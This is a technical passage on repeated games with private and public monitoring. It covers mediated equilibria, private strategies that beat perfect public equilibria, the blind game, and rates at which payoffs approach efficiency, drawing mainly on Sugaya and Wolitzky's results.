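When the condition on wᵢ holds, applying the operator repeatedly, starting from the set of all feasible payoffs, gives the limit of the mediated equilibrium payoffs. The recursion works because players who obey reveal their recommendations through their actions, so as long as everyone obeys, all players know the mediator's full history.

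In the original method, punishments also had to come from the set W, since nobody would carry out a punishment that was not itself an equilibrium. The mediator avoids this problem by hiding the punishment from the player who carries it out. It usually recommends the intended actions, but occasionally it recommends another combination at random, and any combination can come up. If player 1 disobeys, the mediator starts telling player 2 to minmax player 1. Player 2 saw what player 1 did but does not know what player 1 was told to do, so it attributes both player 1's unusual action and its own unusual instructions to the mediator's random recommendations. It obeys because it believes the normal plan is still in force.

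This scheme deliberately creates the unwitting punishment seen in the earlier two-period example. It requires private strategies because player 2 must act on advice that only player 2 has heard. If the recommendations were public, player 2 would see the deviation and might refuse to punish. Prokopovych and Smith kept their recursion closer to the original by using a device whose messages do not depend on whether players obeyed earlier ones. Their punishments must therefore be equilibria that everyone can recognise.

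### What the bound excludes

A price-setting example shows the bound at work. Two firms each choose a price war or a low, medium or high price. These are some of their payoffs:

| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's payoff | Firm 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 65 | 65 |
| Medium | High | 85 | 35 |
| Low | High | 90 | 15 |
| Low | Low | 40 | 40 |
| Low | Price war | 25 | 30 |

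A firm's minmax payoff and its largest gain from deviating are both 25, so the condition holds if δ is above 5/13. At δ = 1/2, each wᵢ is 50.

Firm 1 does best by charging the low price today while firm 2 charges the high one. Firm 2 gets 15 but could get 40 by also charging the low price. It will keep its price high only if it expects at least 50 from tomorrow on, and then firm 1 can get at most 75. Firm 1's average is therefore (90 + 75)/2 = 82.5. If the only constraints were feasibility and firm 2's minmax payoff, firm 1 could average 87.5. The difference is due entirely to impatience, and private signals cannot eliminate it.

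For the prisoner's dilemma, the bound is much less useful. Above δ = 1/2, mediated players can reach the whole efficient frontier of the feasible and individually rational set, so the bound excludes nothing there. Because it must hold for all private monitoring structures, including very accurate ones, we cannot use it to measure how much an error rate of 0.1 reduces the players' payoffs. However, the bound is exact for an observer who does not know what the players see, if signals may depend on the whole past. It is also exact for signals that depend only on current actions if the players can talk and have access to correlated private signals before the game starts.

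Sugaya and Wolitzky extend the approach to less patient players by first removing actions that no promise of future rewards could support. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating today lowers a player's payoff by 1, and the best conceivable reward is to get 2 instead of 0 in every later period. If δ is below 1/3, this reward is too small, so no monitoring structure can support cooperation. Between 1/3 and 1/2, neither version of the condition holds.

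### When seeing less helps

It may seem that no condition should be necessary, since the mediated game offers perfect monitoring and free advice. Sugaya and Wolitzky give a counterexample with δ = 1/6 and these payoffs:

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays M | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays U | 2, 2 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Player 1 plays D | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 plays T | 0, 3 | 6, −3 | −6, −3 |
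| Player 1 plays B | 0, −3 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |

The payoffs add up to more than 3 only at (U, L), where player 1 could gain 1 by playing D instead. Because the players are so impatient, preventing this takes a continuation payoff of at least 5. Only (T, M) gives player 1 a high enough payoff, and the players must play it with probability at least 3/5 in the period after (U, L).

Under perfect monitoring, player 2 has seen (U, L) and knows what will follow. If player 1 plays T with probability 3/5, playing M gives player 2 an average payoff of at most 0, even with the best possible future, while playing L gives at least 1/2. Player 2 therefore refuses to play M, so player 1 loses its reward and (U, L) is impossible. The two payoffs cannot total more than 3, whatever the mediator recommends.

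Private signals can do better. In odd periods, player 1 plays U with probability 1/3 and D with probability 2/3, while player 2 plays L. Player 2 does not see player 1's action, only a signal, which is m after U and equally likely to be m or r after D. In even periods, player 1 plays T after U and B after D, while player 2 plays M after m and R after r.

After seeing m, player 2 thinks U and D are equally likely, since (1/3)/(1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2. It therefore expects T and B with equal probability, so all three of its actions give 0 on average and it is willing to play M. After seeing r, it knows that B will follow, and R is a best reply. Player 1 is indifferent between U and D in odd periods, because U gives 2 now and 6 next period, which is worth 1 today, while D gives 3 now and 0 next period.

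The payoffs total 10/3 on average in odd periods and 3 in even ones. The discounted average is 23/7, or about 3.29, which is more than any mediator can achieve with perfect monitoring.

Rewarding player 1 hurts player 2, who accepts the loss only because it cannot tell that situation apart from one in which M is profitable. With better information, player 2 could act differently in the two situations. A player who sees more has more ways to deviate, and each adds an incentive constraint. Secrecy between the players can even replace private signals. If player 2 has two versions of L that player 1 cannot tell apart, and the meanings of m and r are swapped between them, the signals can be public while only player 2 knows what they mean.

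The condition on wᵢ excludes such cases because it ensures that patience alone can make both players follow any recommendation. At δ = 1/6, player 2 gives up six units today by playing M against T, and no feasible future payoff can make up for that. Sugaya and Wolitzky state the threshold for this game as 19/25, but their formula gives 59/77 (about 0.77); both are far above 1/6.

With more than two players, the bound can fail even when the condition holds, because several players may be tempted to deviate at the same time. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's example, players 1 and 2 must take turns making a sacrifice. Each turn benefits either player 3 or player 4 at the other's expense. Under perfect monitoring, players 3 and 4 can predict whose turn is likely to come next, and the one about to lose will deviate. If only players 1 and 2 know the order, players 3 and 4 always think both turns equally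 likely and have no reason to deviate.

When players are at least moderately patient, private monitoring can still yield higher payoffs than the mediator, but the gain is at most proportional to 1 − δ. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Bounding payoffs in repeated games with private monitoring*, later found a different recursive upper bound that applies to any number of players, but it is not exact in general.

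## How much private strategies gain

An analyst who calculates only the payoffs of perfect public equilibria (PPE) leaves out whatever players could gain by acting on private information. Depending on what the signals reveal, that gain can be zero or almost the whole benefit of cooperation.

### Defecting as a test

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, the players see a public signal that is good with probability 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.8 if one defects and 0.1 if both defect. A joint project that usually succeeds when one partner is idle, but usually fails when both are, would produce signals like these.

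Public strategies do badly here because a single defection is hard to notice. By Wolitzky's formula, the best pure, strongly symmetric PPE yields 1 − 0.1/0.1 = 0, so such equilibria sustain no cooperation. If both players defect at random with probability d, the signal becomes more informative and the best symmetric payoff is 5d/(1 + 6d) − 2d, which peaks at about 0.11 when d is about 0.1. Patient players can get close to 1/2 each by taking turns as the lone cooperator, but no PPE gives them more than 1 in total. In the first period of the PPE with the highest total, either one player is certain to defect, which limits the total to 1, or both may cooperate, which requires punishments that limit the total to 0.23.

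A player who has just defected can learn much more from the signal than one who has cooperated:

| Player 2's own action | Bad signal if player 1 cooperates | Bad signal if player 1 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Defect | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Player 2 can therefore defect occasionally as a test and punish player 1 only if the signal is bad after one of these tests. Player 1 does not know when player 2 is testing, so it has to behave well all the time. With a public strategy, player 2 would have to respond to a bad signal the same way whether or not it had been testing.

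Suppose each player is in one of two states, R (reward) and P (punishment). In R, a player defects with a small probability ε and otherwise cooperates. It moves to P if it has defected and the signal is bad. In P, it always defects, and after a good signal it returns to R with probability s. Let V_R and V_P be player 1's average payoffs when player 2 is in R and in P. If player 2 is in R, player 1's payoffs from cooperating and from defecting today are

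- cooperate: (1 − δ)(1 − 2ε) + δ[V_R − 0.2ε(V_R − V_P)]
- defect: (1 − δ)(2 − 2ε) + δ[V_R − 0.9ε(V_R − V_P)]

They are equal if 0.7δε(V_R − V_P) = 1 − δ. Substituting this into the first line gives V_R = 1 − 2ε − 0.2/0.7, or about 0.714 − 2ε.

If player 2 is in P, cooperating costs player 1 one unit today and raises the probability of a good signal from 0.1 to 0.8. The same reasoning gives V_P = 0.1/0.7, or about 0.143, and s must equal ε. The difference between V_R and V_P is then about 0.571 − 2ε, so the test probability has to satisfy

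ε(0.571 − 2ε) = (1 − δ)/(0.7δ).

At δ = 0.99, the smaller solution is ε = 0.028, and each player gets about 0.66. The total of 1.32 is more than any PPE can give. At δ = 0.999, the test probability falls to 0.0025 and each player's payoff rises to 0.71, close to its limit of 5/7. When δ is below about 0.972, the equation has no solution, because the players would have to test so often that testing would eliminate the gains from cooperating.

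The payoff formula contains two losses. The first, 2ε, comes from testing, since a cooperator who meets a test gets −1 instead of 1. It disappears as players become more patient. The second, 0.2/0.7 or about 0.29, comes from false alarms during tests, and patience does not reduce it. If players had to punish after ordinary bad signals, the second loss would be 0.1/0.1 = 1, the entire payoff from cooperation.

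Both actions are optimal for each player whatever state the other is in, as in the belief-free equilibria under private monitoring, so the objections to exact indifference apply here too.

### Other examples of a gain

Kandori and Obara introduced two-state private strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with public signals. Under these strategies, each player's best strategy does not depend on the other's state. In a 2003 version of their paper, they report that private strategies can often improve efficiency drastically, and they illustrate this with two kinds of game. The first has few possible signals, and public strategies fail to reach efficient payoffs however patient the players are. The second has many signals and satisfies the folk theorem, so very patient players can come close to efficiency with public strategies too. In this second kind of game, private strategies can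 therefore help only at discount factors short of the limit.

Obara (2000), in *Private Strategy and Efficiency*, gives an example with a larger gap, using partnership games with two public signals, like the one by Radner, Myerson and Maskin in which inefficiency persists. Obara constructs a sequence of these games in which a private-strategy equilibrium approaches the efficient symmetric outcome, while the entire set of PPE payoffs shrinks towards the stage game's Nash equilibrium payoff. Considering only public strategies can therefore miss almost all that the partners could gain from their relationship.

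In other games, private strategies add nothing. Suppose the public signal has a separate part for each player, which depends only on that player's action, and the errors in the parts are independent. A player then can't learn more about the other by defecting. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that if every signal can also follow every action, every Nash equilibrium outcome is also a PPE outcome, at any discount factor.

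Players also have to randomise to gain anything from private strategies, because pure strategies have public equivalents. Karabegovic could therefore leave private histories out of the algorithm for computing pure-strategy payoffs.

Mailath and colleagues found that when players use private strategies, making the public signal less informative can create equilibria that are better for everyone. In their game of rock, paper, scissors, an announcement that revealed both actions would leave the players no private information to coordinate on, and they would get only 1 each in the second round instead of 3/2. By contrast, Kandori showed that a more informative public signal never shrinks the set of PPE payoffs at a given discount factor (cited in Hörner and Takahashi, 2016, *How Fast Do Equilibrium Payoff Sets Converge in Repeated Games?*).

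### How fast public equilibria approach efficiency

These examples do not show how large the gain is in general. For a fixed δ, nobody knows a tractable way to calculate what private strategies can achieve. But when the folk theorem holds, one can compare how quickly the remaining inefficiency disappears as players become more patient.

Hörner and Takahashi studied how fast the payoffs of public equilibria converge as the discount factor δ approaches 1. They observed that the folk theorem for public signals depends on whether the signals satisfy the rank conditions, so it gives the same result for very noisy and very accurate signals that satisfy them. The rate of convergence shows how good an approximation the theorem is when δ is below 1. They proved that when every signal can follow every action, no perfect public equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma comes closer to the payoffs of mutual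 cooperation than a constant times (1 − δ)^(1/2).

The reason is that continuation payoffs have to vary by about 1 − δ to deter defection, as in the folk theorem for public signals, and there is little room for them to vary near a corner like (1, 1). Suppose the closest equilibrium payoffs lie about p from the corner. Today's payoffs can be better than these by only about p, and they have weight 1 − δ, so continuation payoffs can lie only about p(1 − δ) inside the edge of the equilibrium set. Near the corner, the edge has to bend as sharply as a circle of radius about p, and such a circle is only about p(1 − δ)^(1/2) wide at a depth of p(1 − δ).

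Continuation payoffs must vary by about 1 − δ, and the circle allows a width of about p(1 − δ)^(1/2), so p must be at least about (1 − δ)^(1/2). At δ = 0.9999, for example, continuation payoffs must differ by about 0.0001. A p of 0.01 provides enough width, but a p of 0.001 provides only about 0.00001.

Under standard rank conditions, public equilibria approach mutual cooperation at the rate (1 − δ)^(1/2). If 1 − δ is 2 per cent, its square root is about 14 per cent, so the loss can be substantial even for players who seem patient. With perfect monitoring and the same δ, the players could reach the mutual cooperation payoff exactly. Payoffs that hold one player to the minmax are harder to approach, so the rate for the whole set of perfect public equilibrium payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma is (1 − δ)^(1/3), or about 27 per cent in the same example.

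Simple strategies can sometimes approach efficiency at close to the best possible rate. In chip strategies, players keep a running count of the favours they owe each other, as if exchanging chips. *The Chip Strategies Approximately Achieve Efficiency at the Optimal Rate* (Kawahara, 2019) shows that an equilibrium in these strategies approximately achieves efficiency at the rate (1 − δ)^(1/2).

### The blind game

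Hörner and Takahashi left open whether private strategies could speed up convergence. Sugaya and Wolitzky answered the question in *Nonrecursive dynamic incentives* by comparing public equilibria with the best that players could do if the same information were distributed as favourably as possible.

The second case is called the blind game. At the start of every period, a mediator privately recommends an action to each player. After the players act, only the mediator sees the signal, but it does not see the actions. The players remember only their own actions and recommendations. In mediated perfect monitoring, the comparison game discussed earlier, everyone instead sees all past actions.

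The mediator can again imitate players who see the signals themselves, so any limit on payoffs in the blind game also applies to every Nash equilibrium under public monitoring, in public or private strategies. The same limit applies under every private monitoring structure that divides the same signals among the players.

The comparison rests on several assumptions:

- Every signal has positive probability after every combination of actions. This excludes perfect monitoring.
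- Single signals are not too likely to be extremely strong evidence of a deviation. This always holds when the number of actions and signals is finite and every signal is possible.
- Signals satisfy an identification condition. For any two players, payments between them that depend on the signal can make one take the intended action without giving the other a reason to deviate. Payments can also make players willing to minmax someone.

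The limit on what the blind game can achieve holds under the first two conditions alone. The identification condition ensures that public equilibria can come close to that limit.

With finitely many actions, the frontier of feasible payoffs has corners, like (1, 1) in the prisoner's dilemma. Sugaya and Wolitzky consider a corner that the players cannot reach by playing a correlated equilibrium of the stage game. For patient players, all equilibria of the blind game fall short of it by at least a constant times

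[(1 − δ)/(−log(1 − δ))]^(1/2).

Public equilibria come within a constant times (1 − δ)^(1/2), so hiding the signals can improve the rate by at most a factor of (−log(1 − δ))^(1/2).

If the frontier is smoothly curved, as it can be when players choose from a continuous range of actions, the shortfall is of order 1 − δ in both games. Setting all constants to 1 gives the following figures:

| δ | Loss at a corner, public | Loss at a corner, blind | Largest improvement | Loss on a smooth frontier, either game |
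|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.047 | 2.1 times | 0.01 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 0.0033 | 3.0 times | 0.0001 |

The improvement grows very slowly, doubling from 2.1 to 4.3 only when 1 − δ falls from one in a hundred to one in a hundred million. These figures show how the losses change with δ, but they do not predict the losses in any particular game because the theorem does not give the constants. Private information could still make a large difference at a particular discount factor.

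Sugaya and Wolitzky construct a review strategy that achieves this logarithmic improvement in a prisoner's dilemma where only one player is tempted to defect, so the logarithm is not just a by-product of the proof.

### Why pooling signals helps so little

Hiding signals helps mainly because the mediator can collect many of them before acting. Under public monitoring, players learn how each signal affects their future, so each signal needs its own reward or punishment.

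To measure what a signal contributes to incentives, Sugaya and Wolitzky compare its probability p(y|a) under the intended actions with its probability p(y|a′) after a deviation, using the likelihood ratio difference

ℓ(y) = [p(y|a) − p(y|a′)]/p(y|a).

If a player's own signal is good with probability 0.9 when the player cooperates and 0.5 when the player defects, ℓ is 0.44 after a good signal and −4 after a bad one. Bad signals are much stronger evidence, but they are rare enough that ℓ averages zero if the player cooperates.

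Let û be the difference between a player's payoff in some later period and the payoff at the corner. A one-period deviation is unprofitable only if its immediate gain is no more than

E[ℓ × (δû₁ + δ²û₂ + δ³û₃ + …)],

where û₁ belongs to the next period, û₂ to the one after, and so on. Adding up these conditions over all periods, each û is multiplied by the sum of ℓ over all earlier periods. Call this running total L. A single punishment can therefore deter defection in many past periods at once, which is why pooling signals helps.

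At a corner, moving a player's payoff by û causes an efficiency loss proportional to the size of û and contributes to incentives in proportion to L × û. Incentives therefore cause the least efficiency loss when payoffs stay fixed until L is extreme and then change sharply, as in a review with a strict cut-off. But ℓ averages zero in every period whatever has happened before, so L is a martingale, a sum with no predictable drift. The theory of large deviations, which deals with the probabilities of extreme outcomes, shows that such a sum rarely moves far from zero. Extreme values of L, which are the strongest evidence, are so rare that they add little to incentives on average.

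A rough calculation for a review strategy gives the same factor. Discounting limits a useful review to about 1/(1 − δ) periods, or 10,000 at δ = 0.9999. The number of good signals then has a standard deviation of about 100. If the cut-off is z standard deviations below the mean, the chance that one more good signal decides the outcome is about φ(z)/100, where φ is the density of the normal distribution. The punishment can be worth about 10,000 periods' payoffs, so it offsets a gain of 1 from defecting once only if φ(z) is at least about 0.01. This puts the cut-off at most 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, and an innocent player falls below such a cut-off about 0.33 per cent of the time. A public equilibrium loses about 1 per cent on the same scale, so the review reduces the loss by a factor of about three.

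Pooling also has a drawback that offsets much of its benefit. Under public monitoring, players can respond to each signal by transferring a small amount of future payoff from one player to another, which wastes little. A pooled review requires one large punishment, and large changes in payoffs are harder to carry out as transfers.

On a smooth frontier, small transfers waste even less because the loss is proportional to the square of the movement. A mediator there gains at most a constant factor by saving up signals for rare, severe punishments.

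Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a stronger result for a standard model in which a principal pays an agent for effort over many periods. To a first approximation, the loss is exactly the same whether or not the agent sees the signals. It is

[(1 − δ)/δ] × (marginal cost of effort)²/I × K/2,

where I measures how much information the signal carries about effort, and K measures how sharply the principal's best payoff curves as the agent's payoff changes. Under an optimal contract, the agent's continuation payoff stays nearly constant for a long time, so the principal has little to conceal. The practical benefits of feedback, such as helping the agent improve, do not appear in the model, but if the parties are patient, a principal who gives feedback for such reasons loses little by doing so.

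### Why the first example is different

In the example with tests, the gain from private strategies does not disappear as δ approaches 1. The two players' payoffs never total more than 1 in a PPE, but their total under the two-state private strategy approaches 10/7, or about 1.43. This does not contradict the theorem, because the example does not satisfy the identification condition.

As in the earlier noisy prisoner's dilemma, a single signal that is either good or bad cannot show who defected. If a bad signal transferred payoff from player 1 to player 2, player 2 could defect to make that signal more likely, so public punishments have to hurt both players.

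The two-state strategy avoids punishing both players for every bad signal, but its punishments still transfer nothing to the other player. A mediator in the blind game could do better still. Suppose it tells both players to cooperate for ten periods and punishes them only if all ten signals are bad. When both cooperate, the probability of punishment is 0.1¹⁰. If one player defects k times, punishment becomes 2ᵏ times as likely. The mediator can choose a punishment that lowers each player's payoff by 1 on average per ten-period block when both cooperate. Defecting k times then increases the defector's expected loss from punishment by 2ᵏ − 1, which is at least the k units gained.

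Apart from a small correction for discounting within the block, each player loses 0.1 per period and gets 0.9. Longer blocks bring the payoff as close to 1 as the mediator wants. The players must not see the signals, because after the first good one they would know that the block could no longer lead to punishment. They must also be very patient, because the punishment in this simple scheme has to be worth ten billion units of today's payoff, so 1 − δ cannot be much above one in ten billion.

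Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that earlier work found large benefits from withholding feedback in settings where players could not transfer continuation payoffs, either because the signals did not identify the deviator, as here, or because the type of equilibrium prevented transfers. Matsushima's reviews, for example, greatly improve on belief-free punishments after each signal, but neither kind of punishment benefits the player who carries it out.

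A model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom rules out transfers in another way. An agent works for many periods but is paid and consumes only once, at the end. If the agent gets no feedback, the principal can come close to the best possible profit by judging all the results together. With feedback, profit stays below that level however long the work lasts, because the principal has no later periods in which to reward or punish the agent gradually.

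### Monitoring precision and patience

The rates of convergence apply when the signals stay fixed as patience increases. But in many applications, patience and the quality of monitoring change together. For example, two firms that review their prices every day instead of every month discount the payoff from their next decision less, but they also learn less before making it.

In *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky measure how detectable a deviation is by the variance of ℓ. They prove that in every Nash equilibrium, under public or private monitoring, each player's average gain from a given deviation satisfies

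gain ≤ [δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of the player's payoff]^(1/2),

where all three quantities are averages over the whole game, weighted by discounting. The bound also holds in the blind game.

The proof starts from the fact that no player wants to deviate. A player's continuation payoff must therefore vary with the signals, and it must vary more if deviations are harder to detect. Because of discounting, this variation must appear fairly soon in the payoffs the player actually receives. Sugaya and Wolitzky add up the required variance one period at a time. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 8* that this gives a recursive bound even though the equilibria themselves are not recursive.

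Earlier bounds, including the one by Pai, Roth and Ullman for large populations, were derived by considering each history separately and grew in proportion to 1/(1 − δ). This bound grows only with the square root of 1/(1 − δ), which at δ = 0.9999 is 100 rather than 10,000. Players can create very strong incentives after one particular history by making much of the future depend on it, but they cannot do so after every history.

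Sugaya and Wolitzky apply the bound to the same prisoner's dilemma used here, with an independent signal of each player's action. If each signal is wrong with probability 0.1, the detectability of defection is about 7.1. At δ = 0.9, the bound caps the players' average payoff at about 0.997, which rules out almost nothing.

The bound becomes useful when monitoring is poor. If each signal is wrong with probability 0.49, detectability falls to 0.0016. At δ = 0.9, the players can then cooperate together in at most about 3.5 per cent of periods, weighted by discounting. At δ = 0.9999, the limit rises to about 98 per cent with the same signals. The bound depends on the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ, which is 0.016 in the first case and 16 in the second.

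When this ratio is small enough, play is on average close to a correlated equilibrium of the stage game, no matter which players see which signals. When it is large, Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a folk theorem for public signals that have a separate, independent component for each player. The theorem covers payoffs that are better for everyone than some average of stage-game Nash equilibrium payoffs, and it requires that no signal be too rare relative to 1 − δ. Public strategies can therefore support cooperation over much of the range where any strategies could.

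If players act more frequently while observing a continuous stream of noisy information, detectability and 1 − δ shrink in proportion. Wolitzky notes that partial cooperation is typically possible in this intermediate case. The comparison between public equilibria and the blind game also extends to changing signals. Under a further condition on the size of the necessary transfers, the same rates hold with 1 − δ divided by a measure of monitoring precision.

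The impossibility result for large groups mentioned earlier uses the information that signals can carry per person in place of detectability. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a near converse, a folk theorem for such groups under a new identification condition.
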